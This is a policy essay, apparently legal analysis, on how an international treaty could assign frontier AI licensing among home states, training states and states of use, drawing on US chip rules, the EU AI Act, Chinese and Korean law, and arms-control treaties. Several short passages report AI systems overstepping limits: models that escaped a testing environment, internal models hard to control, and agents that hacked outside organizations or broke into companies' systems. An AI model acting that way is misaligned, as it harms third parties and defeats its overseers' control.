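In June the United States acted as Anthropic's home state, but under the November rule it may not be the home state of either company in a transaction. A Malaysian data center that rents chips to a Chinese developer may need permission from Washington because of where the chips' technology comes from. The supplier needs a license because the developer is Chinese, but the United States issues it, not China. The rule shows that officials can write a parent-headquarters test into a worldwide licensing system,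 but other home states could not enforce one in the same way because few of them supply anything that foreign data centers need as much as American chips.

The rule also treats companies in the same country differently depending on where they are headquartered. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt as long as they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore receive chips without a license, while a local competitor needs one. A treaty that gave home states the same freedom would let them put foreign companies at a disadvantage in the name of safety.

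These countries have a lot at stake in the rule. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and that its trade minister told operators to comply. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the rule may threaten projects that rely on demand from Chinese companies. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) quotes a more cautious statement from Singapore's ministries, which said they were studying the rule and discussing access for local companies with US officials.

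These governments can do little to resist. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and Stan lists import restrictions and further license requirements among the possible penalties. China is better able to resist, and its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, though EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the ministry did not specify any.

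Criddle's objection to laws that a foreign people has not accepted applies here, since neither Malaysia nor Singapore agreed to the American rule. A treaty could meet the objection by obtaining their consent in advance and giving them a right to notice and consultation before a home state's decision closed a data center or withdrew a model on their territory. They would probably ask for that right, since an American letter cut off their citizens' access to two models in June and an American regulation forced their companies to change contracts in November.

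### Proving nationality

The June letter and the November remote-access rule also define a foreign company differently. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter treated any entity not incorporated in the United States as foreign. The rule goes by a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. A Delaware subsidiary of a Beijing company was therefore not foreign under the letter but counts as Chinese under the rule. An Irish subsidiary of a California company was foreign under the letter but could qualify for the rule's exemption for American companies. One department used both tests, for different purposes. If treaty members chose their tests separately, two of them could easily claim the same developer, or each could assign it to the other.

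For individual users, the main problem is that developers lack the information to establish nationality. An email address and a payment card do not prove citizenship, and an internet address shows at most where someone is. It cannot identify a Canadian student in Boston as a foreign national or an American tourist in Paris as a US citizen. Many customers also build an AI model into their own products, so the developer may never learn who the final users are. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. Companies could check passports, but they would then have to protect large collections of identity documents.

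Data centers face a different difficulty, because a customer can hide behind other companies. Garekar writes that operators in Singapore will have to check their clients' direct and indirect ownership to make sure that no client is a shell company for a parent in China or another restricted place. The operator may see only a local company with a local bank account, and its ownership records may be in several countries. The rule applies only to suppliers who know how a data center will use the chips, but US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an operator cannot protect itself by refusing to check.

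Hidden ownership would be less of a problem under a treaty that licensed developers. Perhaps a dozen companies, most of them well known, would apply, compared with millions of users. The authority could require each applicant to name its owners, prove who appoints its directors and report any change, and could refuse the license until the applicant complied. A data center operator has much weaker powers to find out who its customer is, and may lose the business if it asks too many questions.

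## Licensing by each state where the model is used

Few countries have a frontier developer, so home-state licensing would give most governments no say in licensing the models used in their territory. In the four-state example, State D has customers who buy access to the model, but no developer or data center. D could require a license before anyone offers the model to people there, and so could every other state with customers.

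The main argument for licensing by state D, where the model is used, is that people there suffer if the model gives dangerous medical advice or helps a local fraudster, and D's government answers to them. State A, which collects the developer's taxes, has less reason to refuse a license. D also doesn't have to trust A's regulators, because its own officials can test the version sold there.

D has leverage over a foreign company even though it cannot switch off any chips. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, which then had no office in the EU, to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

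A state's leverage over a developer depends on the size of its market. Suppose a developer earns €40 billion a year, 10% of it in the EU and 0.1% in a small country. Leaving the EU would cost it €4 billion a year. Leaving the small country would cost €40 million, so the developer might well leave rather than change a model for that country's regulator. Small states would therefore do better to license jointly.

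Refusing a license also protects D only against what people do with the model in D. A criminal in another country can still use the model to attack a hospital in D. Licensing by the state of use therefore works better against harms to customers than against cyberattacks or pandemics that start abroad.

### What EU law requires of foreign developers

The EU's AI Act is the most developed law of this kind, although it imposes regulatory duties rather than requiring a license. *EU AI Act* (2024), the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a model and markets it under its own name. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free.

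The European Commission's guidelines interpret "placing on the market" broadly. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a developer places a model on the market by offering it through a cloud service, a chatbot or a phone app, or by uploading it to a public repository. Indirect supply can also count. If an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian company that builds it into an app for German customers, the American developer is normally the model's provider under EU law, but the Canadian company becomes the provider if the developer has clearly excluded such use.

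A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorized representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives officials someone in the EU to question, but the provider pays any fines for breaching the model rules.

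The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with €40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, or 30% of its EU revenue.

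So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that two months later the Commission was still seeking details from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

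Uuk also summarizes an open letter in which three civil society groups point out to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Their worry is reasonable. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a testing environment in May. Unless it pays for its own testers, a state of use that does not want to rely on a foreign regulator may end up relying on the developer.

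None of this amounts to a license, because the developer of a very large model must notify the Commission but does not have to wait for an answer. EU legislators could have written an approval procedure for frontier models, as the Act does for companies that want to test certain high-risk systems, such as hiring software, in real-world conditions before selling them. Those companies need approval from the member state where the trial takes place, but can normally treat the trial as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days.

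### China and South Korea

China comes closer to prior approval. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The rules on algorithms allow ten working days after launch for the filing, so it is formally a notice. In practice, it works as a license, because companies submit their test results and wait for the authorities to accept the filing before they open the service to the public.

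The tests mainly concern the content of a model's answers. A 2024 technical standard requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of permitted ones. Most of the listed risks involve political content, discrimination, business misconduct or violations of personal rights. A model that passes could still be very good at hacking, so a treaty on frontier risks could use China's procedure but would need different tests.

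The Chinese measures also cover foreign services, and the CAC can have other agencies block any that break the rules. But the measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese company could therefore train a model, use it internally and sell access to it in Brazil without this approval.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It explicitly applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it meets one of several size thresholds, such as an average of one million daily users in Korea. Developers of very large models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry, but they need not wait for its approval.

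The Korean government can order a company to stop or correct a violation, and can fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for disobeying. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that size would hardly matter to a frontier developer, so Korea's main leverage is the threat to the developer's business there.

| | EU | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
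| Foreign developer covered when | It places a model on the EU market | It offers a service to the mainland public | Its conduct affects the Korean market or users |
| Approval before release | No | In practice, for most public chatbots | No |
| Local representative | Required, with an open-source exemption for less capable models | Not required by the 2023 measures | Required above certain sizes |
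| Main sanctions | Restriction or recall, fines up to 3% of turnover | Blocking or suspension of the service | Corrective orders, small fines |

### Models that never reach a market

All three systems apply mainly when a developer offers something to the public. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been hard to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, a state that licensed only public releases would never receive an application for their most dangerous models.

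The companies could still profit from such a model by having it write software or help design its successor. Even a model intended for sale may be available only internally for a long time first. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

Lawyers disagree about how far EU law covers models before they reach the market. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, but the Commission told Soares that developers of advanced models must manage risks from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Both can be true of a model that eventually goes on sale in the EU, since its developer can owe duties that cover training. It remains unclear whether those duties apply if the developer never sells the model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom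 Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation focused on the moment of sale.

The European Commission has tried to close part of the gap by treating some internal use as placing a model on the market. Its *General FAQ* says this applies when a company uses a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that runs part of a chatbot service sold in Germany would probably count, but one that only runs experiments for a future model might not. The FAQ also says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

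In the version that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, Recital 97 of the Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to outsiders and do not affect anyone's rights. But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". A recital guides how the articles are interpreted but cannot create a duty that they lack.

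Pistillo concludes from the Act's wording that it arguably covers most internal use, except for systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. The Act covers AI systems, meaning complete applications, when someone places them on the market or puts them into service, and putting a system into service includes a company's own use. It covers general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market, so a bare model used internally seems to fall outside it. But companies rarely use a bare model. They connect it to tools and permissions, which turns it into a system. Under Recital 97, a model built into a system that its developer has put into service counts as being on the market.

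That exception matters because research on new AI models is among the most worrying internal uses. The argument is also limited geographically. The Act defines putting into service as supply for use "in the Union", which is hard to apply to a model that only engineers in San Francisco use. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still cover a foreign company whose EU staff use the system or its research results, but a company could avoid that risk by keeping both away from its European offices. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. That is sound legal advice, but regulators would find it hard to base a license on a duty this uncertain.

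Incidents in 2026 have made the question urgent. Euronews reports in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations. Soares reports that a Google model broke into three companies' systems during a security test.

If a treaty required a license for internal use, it would need a new definition of the state of use. This could be the state where the staff who direct the model are based, usually the developer's home state, or the state where the computers run it, usually one with large data centers. Either way, the kinds of states that already have jurisdiction would license internal use, and countries with only customers would have no role.

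### Models with published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes the model available in every country at once. Under the Commission's guidelines, the upload places the model on the EU market even if someone else hosts the repository. If a hundred states each required a license to publish, the developer would need all hundred licenses before uploading the weights. One state's refusal would block publication worldwide if the developer complied. If it published anyway, the refusal would have little effect, because people in that state could download the model as easily as anyone else.

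A state can fine the company, block the download page and forbid local businesses to use the model. But even a recall power like the Commission's has little effect once copies are on thousands of private computers.

Control over sales also gives D less leverage over a developer that gives its model away. The developer may have no customers or assets in D, and courts elsewhere generally do not collect another state's fines. EU law relaxes some duties for open-source models, including the duty to appoint a representative, but keeps them for the most capable ones. A foreign laboratory that publishes one of these most capable models legally owes the same safety duties as one that sells access, but the Commission has fewer sales to block if the laboratory does not comply.

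Some developers respond by excluding certain places in their license terms. The license for HunyuanVideo, a video model that the Chinese company Tencent published in December 2024, excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. A user in Paris who downloads the model has no right to use it, but nothing in the file prevents them. Under the guidelines, a clear exclusion can also shift responsibility to whoever builds the model into a product for Europe. Europe could then face risk from the copies with no developer responsible for them.

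Publication should therefore be decided once, before the upload. The treaty could assign that decision to the developer's home state and require that state to give other members time to object. States where the model is used would lose their separate vetoes, but they would gain a say while publication could still be prevented.

### Making market access depend on training

The same timing problem affects licensing by the state of use more generally. By the time a developer applies to sell a model in D, a thief may have copied the weights or the model may have attacked someone. The developer will also want to recover its costs somewhere, whatever D decides.

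Supporters can reply that D's officials don't have to wait. D could announce that nobody may sell a model there unless its developer met certain conditions during training, such as protecting the weights and testing saved copies of the model. A developer that wanted D's customers would then have to meet those conditions in B and C, even though D has no authority there.

EU law already works this way for copyright. William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* explains that, under Recital 106, providers of general-purpose models are expected to comply with EU copyright law wherever they train them, so that none gains an advantage from weaker rules abroad. The EU's voluntary code of practice also covers safety during development. Pistillo quotes a commitment to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed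 the code, but unlike a license, it lets the developer make the first judgment about whether the risks are acceptable.

Shemtov (2026), in *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, argues that the UK should not copy the EU's approach to copyright. Shemtov thinks the approach has an uncertain legal basis, is hard to reconcile with the territorial character of copyright, and would discourage investment and restrict access to advanced AI. The territorial objection applies only partly to licensing, because copyright traditionally governs copying country by country, whereas careless training can make the product itself more dangerous in D. The economic objection is serious for a small market, since a developer can stay away.

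Trade law offers some support for such conditions. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held in 1998 that conserving turtles could justify such a ban, but that the United States had applied it unfairly, partly by requiring other countries to adopt essentially the same program as its own. The Appellate Body accepted a more flexible version in 2001. Different trade rules apply to online access to a model, because it is a service, but D would still be wise to accept foreign safeguards that work as well as its own.

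A state can check production abroad by making inspection a condition of sale, as the US does with drugs. Since 2012, US law has treated a drug as adulterated, which makes it illegal to sell in the US, if the factory's owner refuses an American inspection. The inspectors cannot enter a factory in India by force, but the owner has a strong reason to let them in. D could make the same demand of a data center in B, provided that B consents.

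A drug factory, though, makes the same product for years, while a training run may last three months and never be repeated. Inspectors who arrive when the model goes on sale will find the chips running other work. D would therefore have to require developers to apply before training if they might later want to sell there. A developer could claim that it had no such plans at the time, so D would need to refuse late applications or demand records that nobody could have altered afterwards. If every state of use did this, one training run would need approval from each of them.

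The threat of exclusion also fails against anyone who does not need customers in D. A military laboratory sells nothing there, and a company that expects an internal model to put it years ahead of its rivals may accept losing some sales, especially if its older models can stay on the market.

Treaty members could use access to their markets more effectively by acting together. Each would refuse to admit any model trained without a license from the state named in the treaty, so D would check a certificate instead of investigating the training run. If members accounted for 60% of the developer's €40 billion annual revenue, training without a license would put €24 billion a year at risk, compared with €40 million if one small country acted alone. D would have to trust another state's regulator on training, but it could still test the finished model before release.

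## Leaving both choices to each state

D can rely on another state's certificate only if the treaty names that state and defines what it must license. Negotiators may fail to agree on either point, and there are reasons not to try. The treaty could instead contain one general duty, for example:

*Each member shall require a license for AI activities that could cause serious harm in other countries, and shall enforce that requirement effectively.*

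Each member would choose its own trigger and decide whether to license training on its territory, the work of its companies abroad, foreign models on its market, or some combination. States A, B, C and D could probably all join without changing their thresholds.

### Who comes close to this view

Nobody appears to have published a draft AI treaty that requires licensing but leaves both choices to each state. The closest arguments concern AI rules in general. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) predicts that attempts to impose uniformity "will almost certainly fail", because governments have different priorities and want control over the data and models in their own countries. It recommends a narrow set of shared standards with room for local adaptation. Its model is TCP/IP, the internet's basic communication rules, which let very different networks exchange data. This model may not suit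 licensing, because a network that ignores TCP/IP cuts itself off, while a state with a weak licensing law may attract developers.

Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, report the conclusions of an expert meeting on a planned British law. They want Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, but keep a power to prevent harm directly in emergencies. They think well-designed domestic law can influence companies abroad without raising hard questions of extraterritoriality. They concede that no state can create a system of mutual assurances alone, so even this plan needs some international agreement.

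The nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (reproduced on Government.nl) came close to leaving both choices to each state. The declaration relies on safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, but it does not require those authorities to license anything.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and finds international governance inadequate altogether. It proposes that a legislature authorize a commission to license private bodies, which would set standards for AI developers. But it prefers that the US federal government adopt the scheme, so that one legal standard applies nationwide. A company that sells its model in a hundred countries could ask for an international standard for the same reason.

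### The case for discretion

Knowledge about AI changes faster than treaties do. A ministry can often change its own regulations within months, while the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 20 months to add one group of nerve agents to an annex. States could also try different triggers at the same time. If capability tests proved unreliable, only the states that had chosen them would need to switch. But how freely officials can change a trigger depends on national law. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let American officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it.

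States also have different legal systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 define general-purpose AI in their rules or policies. Fifteen use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces, and only the EU and South Korea add a quantitative trigger. A treaty with a FLOP threshold would require most of these governments to write a new kind of rule. A quarter of the instruments in the study cover a single sector, such as finance or the courts, and a state might prefer to build on a regulator it already trusts. But a financial regulator that supervises how banks use chatbots has no obvious power over a training run. Under a loose treaty, a government could present a single-sector law as compliance without licensing any frontier AI activity.

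Governments also tolerate different amounts of risk. Scher et al. and Miotti et al. propose bans with starting thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand. Two governments that disagreed this much could still sign up to the same general duty.

Security agencies also have reason to resist a common trigger, because it would require them to share their tests. The United States keeps its benchmarks for hacking ability secret. Under a general duty, it could use them for licensing without disclosing them. Other members could not then tell whether a model was exempt from licensing because it was harmless or because the United States had set the licensing threshold too high.

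A looser duty may also attract more parties. A government that opposes global control of AI, as the Trump administration does, gives up less by promising effective national licensing than by accepting someone else's threshold. A vague treaty that includes the United States and China is arguably better than an exact one that includes neither.

Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers recommend international agreements over domestic regulation for two reasons. First, the hardware supply chain is global, so states need one another's help to verify compliance. Second, harm from AI crosses borders. A general duty would meet these concerns only if members also reviewed one another's practice and could act on weak laws. Similar duties in other fields have had mixed results.

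### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure related materials and maintain "appropriate effective" controls on exports and transit, with penalties for violations.

The resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective". It only calls on states to draw up lists of controlled goods "when necessary", and the WTO confirms that each may adopt whatever list it considers appropriate. The definition of related materials includes items on national control lists, so each state partly decides how far its own duty extends. The resolution has no rule on which state must act when a broker in one country arranges a shipment between two others.

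Implementation has been slow. The Council asked for first reports within six months, but in March 2026, almost 22 years after the resolution was adopted, Security Council Report (2026), an organization that follows the Council's work, counted reports from 185 of the UN's 193 members. The committee that monitors the resolution cannot learn much about enforcement from a first report, since a state can describe a law that nobody applies. The 1540 Committee (2011) recognized that "much work remains to be done". In November 2025 the committee noted significant progress but called full implementation "a long-term task". Its first voluntary technical guide to national export controls took more than 21 years to appear. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes the guide as a key milestone.

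Malaysia's case shows that discretion can delay a country's first law but let it adapt that law quickly. Before the resolution, a Malaysian company had made centrifuge parts that a smuggling network shipped toward Libya's nuclear weapons program. Malaysian police cleared the company, and the country had no comprehensive law on such exports until its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, six years after the resolution. In July 2025, Malaysia used the act to require permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips, without waiting for an international body to list them. But developers release several generations of AI models in six years, so a licensing treaty would need a deadline for the first national law.

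Resolution 1540 is weak evidence that loose duties attract parties, because states did not choose to join it. The Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind every UN member. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the permanent members negotiated the text in a small circle, which caused some consternation among other states. Those states may have found the result easier to accept because they could choose their own controls. The Council could do the same for AI only if neither the United States nor China used its veto.

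### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional weapons from warships to rifles, binds only the states that join it. The text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015) requires each party to maintain a national control system and a control list, and to send the list to the treaty's secretariat, which shares it with the other parties. Each party must also authorize arms exports before they take place, so the treaty in effect requires export licensing.

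The exporting state decides whether to allow an export, using criteria set by the treaty. It must refuse if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or certain war crimes. In other cases, it assesses several dangers, including serious violations of human rights, and must refuse if it finds an "overriding risk".

States have less freedom over what to put on their lists. For the seven categories of heavy weapons, a national definition may not cover less than the descriptions in the UN Register of Conventional Arms, though parties may control more. The treaty refers to the descriptions in use when it entered into force in December 2014, so its minimum did not change when UN members added a separate entry for armed drones to the Register in 2016. A minimum for AI would become outdated much faster, so its drafters should refer to the current version of an annex.

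The duty to regulate brokers, who arrange sales between others, is looser. Each party must regulate brokering "under its jurisdiction", and its measures "may include" registration or written authorization. A state can therefore require registration instead of a license. If an AI treaty used the same wording, a government could comply by keeping a register of developers without licensing them.

Control Arms' *CSP2018 WGETI Intervention on National Control Lists* (2018), a statement by a coalition of campaign groups, warned that states with little arms production or trade might adopt narrow lists based on the treaty's minimum. A country without large data centers would similarly have little reason to write a careful trigger, and a developer might arrive before the country wrote a better one. The official guide to national control systems offers only limited help because it is "voluntary" and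 "non-prescriptive" (ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, 2019). In recent years, roughly a third of the parties that owed an annual report on their arms trade have not filed one.

Parties have also reached opposite decisions about the same buyer. Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia in late 2018, while France continued to supply it. Because each government may judge the risk for itself, this difference does not prove that either broke the treaty. A licensing treaty with a similar test would let one state approve a model that another had refused, and neither could easily show that the other had broken the treaty.

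Leaving decisions to national authorities did not persuade every state to join the treaty. It has more than 110 parties, but Russia and India have stayed out. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, signed in September 2013, as Alley notes in *Firing Blanks*, but never ratified it, and in 2019 the first Trump administration announced that it did not intend to.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

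The Council of Europe (2024) convention gives states even more freedom in how they regulate private companies. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other private actors, a party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

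The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* already differ. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act, for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not name any, so other governments cannot learn from its declaration what a company in Ukraine will have to do.

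The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly raised this problem before the convention opened for signature. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", which could create a significant loophole. The loophole would be much larger in a treaty on frontier AI, because private companies build most of the models the treaty would have to cover.

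A licensing treaty with the convention's exclusions would also omit military laboratories and most training runs, which are much of what such a treaty is meant to cover. The convention does not cover national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

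There is no national practice to review yet. By the end of June 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but the Dutch Treaty Database recorded only one ratification, the EU's. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. Each party must submit its first report within two years of joining. The number of signatories supports the idea that freedom of choice attracts governments, but signing commits them to much less than ratifying does.

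### A minimum that states may exceed

A treaty can limit national discretion without removing it. For example, it could forbid members to set their training thresholds above 10^26 FLOP but let them choose lower ones. States A, B and C would just meet this requirement, and D, with a threshold of 10^25, would be stricter than required. The Council of Europe convention and the preamble of the Arms Trade Treaty allow stricter national measures.

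The minimum must specify which activities a state has to cover, because otherwise states could not compare different kinds of trigger. For example, a member state that licensed only companies with large research budgets could miss a smaller company's training run above 10^26 FLOP. It would have to add a rule for such runs, but could keep its budget trigger for everything below that figure.

The EU controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Member states share one list of these goods, but each can add items for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for certain chipmaking machines. The European Commission explained in the 1990s that dual-use goods could move freely inside the single market only if member states harmonized their export controls to some minimum extent. Otherwise an exporter could have moved goods to the member state with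 the weakest controls and exported them from there.

AI developers can move training between countries fairly easily by renting chips elsewhere, so an AI treaty needs a common core of rules for all members. Extra rules set by individual members are most useful for risks that only some members recognize. One member might also require a license for models trained on biological data, and the others could adopt the same rule if it worked.

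### Agreeing on the state but not the trigger

The trigger determines whether an activity needs a license, and the choice of state determines who decides on the application. Existing instruments combine these two choices in different ways.

| Instrument | What states must control | Which state decides |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Broad categories, with details left to each state | No general rule |
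| Arms Trade Treaty, exports | National list above a common minimum | Exporting state |
| EU dual-use controls | Common list plus national additions | Usually the member state where the exporter is established |
| Council of Europe AI convention, private actors | Each party chooses its measures | No general rule |

An AI treaty could likewise name the licensing state and leave open what triggers the need for a license. Negotiators might find this easier than agreeing on a compute threshold. The candidates for licensing state are the state of training, the home state and the state of use, and that list will hardly change as models improve. A FLOP threshold may be out of date by the time enough parliaments have ratified the treaty.

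The choice of state still affects which triggers will work. A compute threshold suits the state of training, which can count the chips, and a size trigger suits the home state, which can examine the company's finances. A capability trigger suits a state of use, but the test results come too late for a decision on training. A treaty that names the state of training but doesn't specify the trigger should therefore at least require a trigger that the state can apply before training begins.

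A state's trigger matters more when only that state can license training. Suppose the treaty gives state A this exclusive right. A's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and if A counts the whole run, the model in the four-state example needs one training license. If A then raises its threshold to 10^27, the same run needs none. B and C could no longer require a training license even if they counted the whole run, and D could regulate only the sale. States that give up the right to license training would have good reason to demand a minimum licensing requirement in return.

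## Whether different thresholds cause harm

A common minimum threshold would take years to negotiate, so it is worth the effort only if different thresholds would cause real trouble. Five AI laws already contain numerical triggers, and the EU's figure for the most capable models is a tenth of the figure in the other four. None of the five requires a license, so they are better evidence about disclosure duties than about licensing. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than twelve years to settle a similar disagreement over chemical mixtures.

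### The triggers in five laws

| Law | Compute figure | Company revenue | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP suggests a general-purpose model; the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 | No test | The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | None |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | Developed, deployed or operating in New York |
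| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 | No test for the safety duties | Further risk-based criteria |

The EU's lower figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP probably counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video, but one that only transcribes speech does not. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and a copyright policy. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

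The three American definitions match almost word for word. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and define a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

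California's law requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments and report regularly on the risks of internal use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the law as covering only models that pass both tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) more accurately says that most of the requirements depend on both.

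The revenue test can matter as much as a tenfold difference in compute. A laboratory that trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and earned nothing in its first year would have to meet all the duties for systemic risk if it offered the model in Europe. In California, it would have to do little more than publish a web page and report incidents. The test also takes effect with a delay, so a company whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

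New York's law originally differed from California's. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models above 10^26 operations only if the computation cost more than $100 million. It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if their computation cost more than $5 million. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced New York's test for large developers with California's and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amendment also removed the rule on distilled models.

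California had already weakened its own test by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the bill's sponsors made this change to address opposition. New York and Illinois then adopted the higher figure. Treaty negotiators who want a single threshold are likely to face similar pressure to settle on the most lenient one.

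South Korea's science ministry also took the American figure into account. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the Korean threshold as "at least" 10^26 FLOP, while the American laws require more than that, a difference that will never matter in practice. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reports that the ministry's draft notice combined the compute threshold with risk-based criteria, which could matter more because they might exempt some models above 10^26.

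Two laws with the same compute threshold can also count compute differently. The American texts include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but do not mention synthetic data. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes the compute used to generate it. If a developer spends 3×10^25 FLOP generating text and 8×10^25 training a model on it, the European total is 1.1×10^26 and the American total is arguably 8×10^25. Even if the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, this model would be above the European threshold and arguably below the American one.

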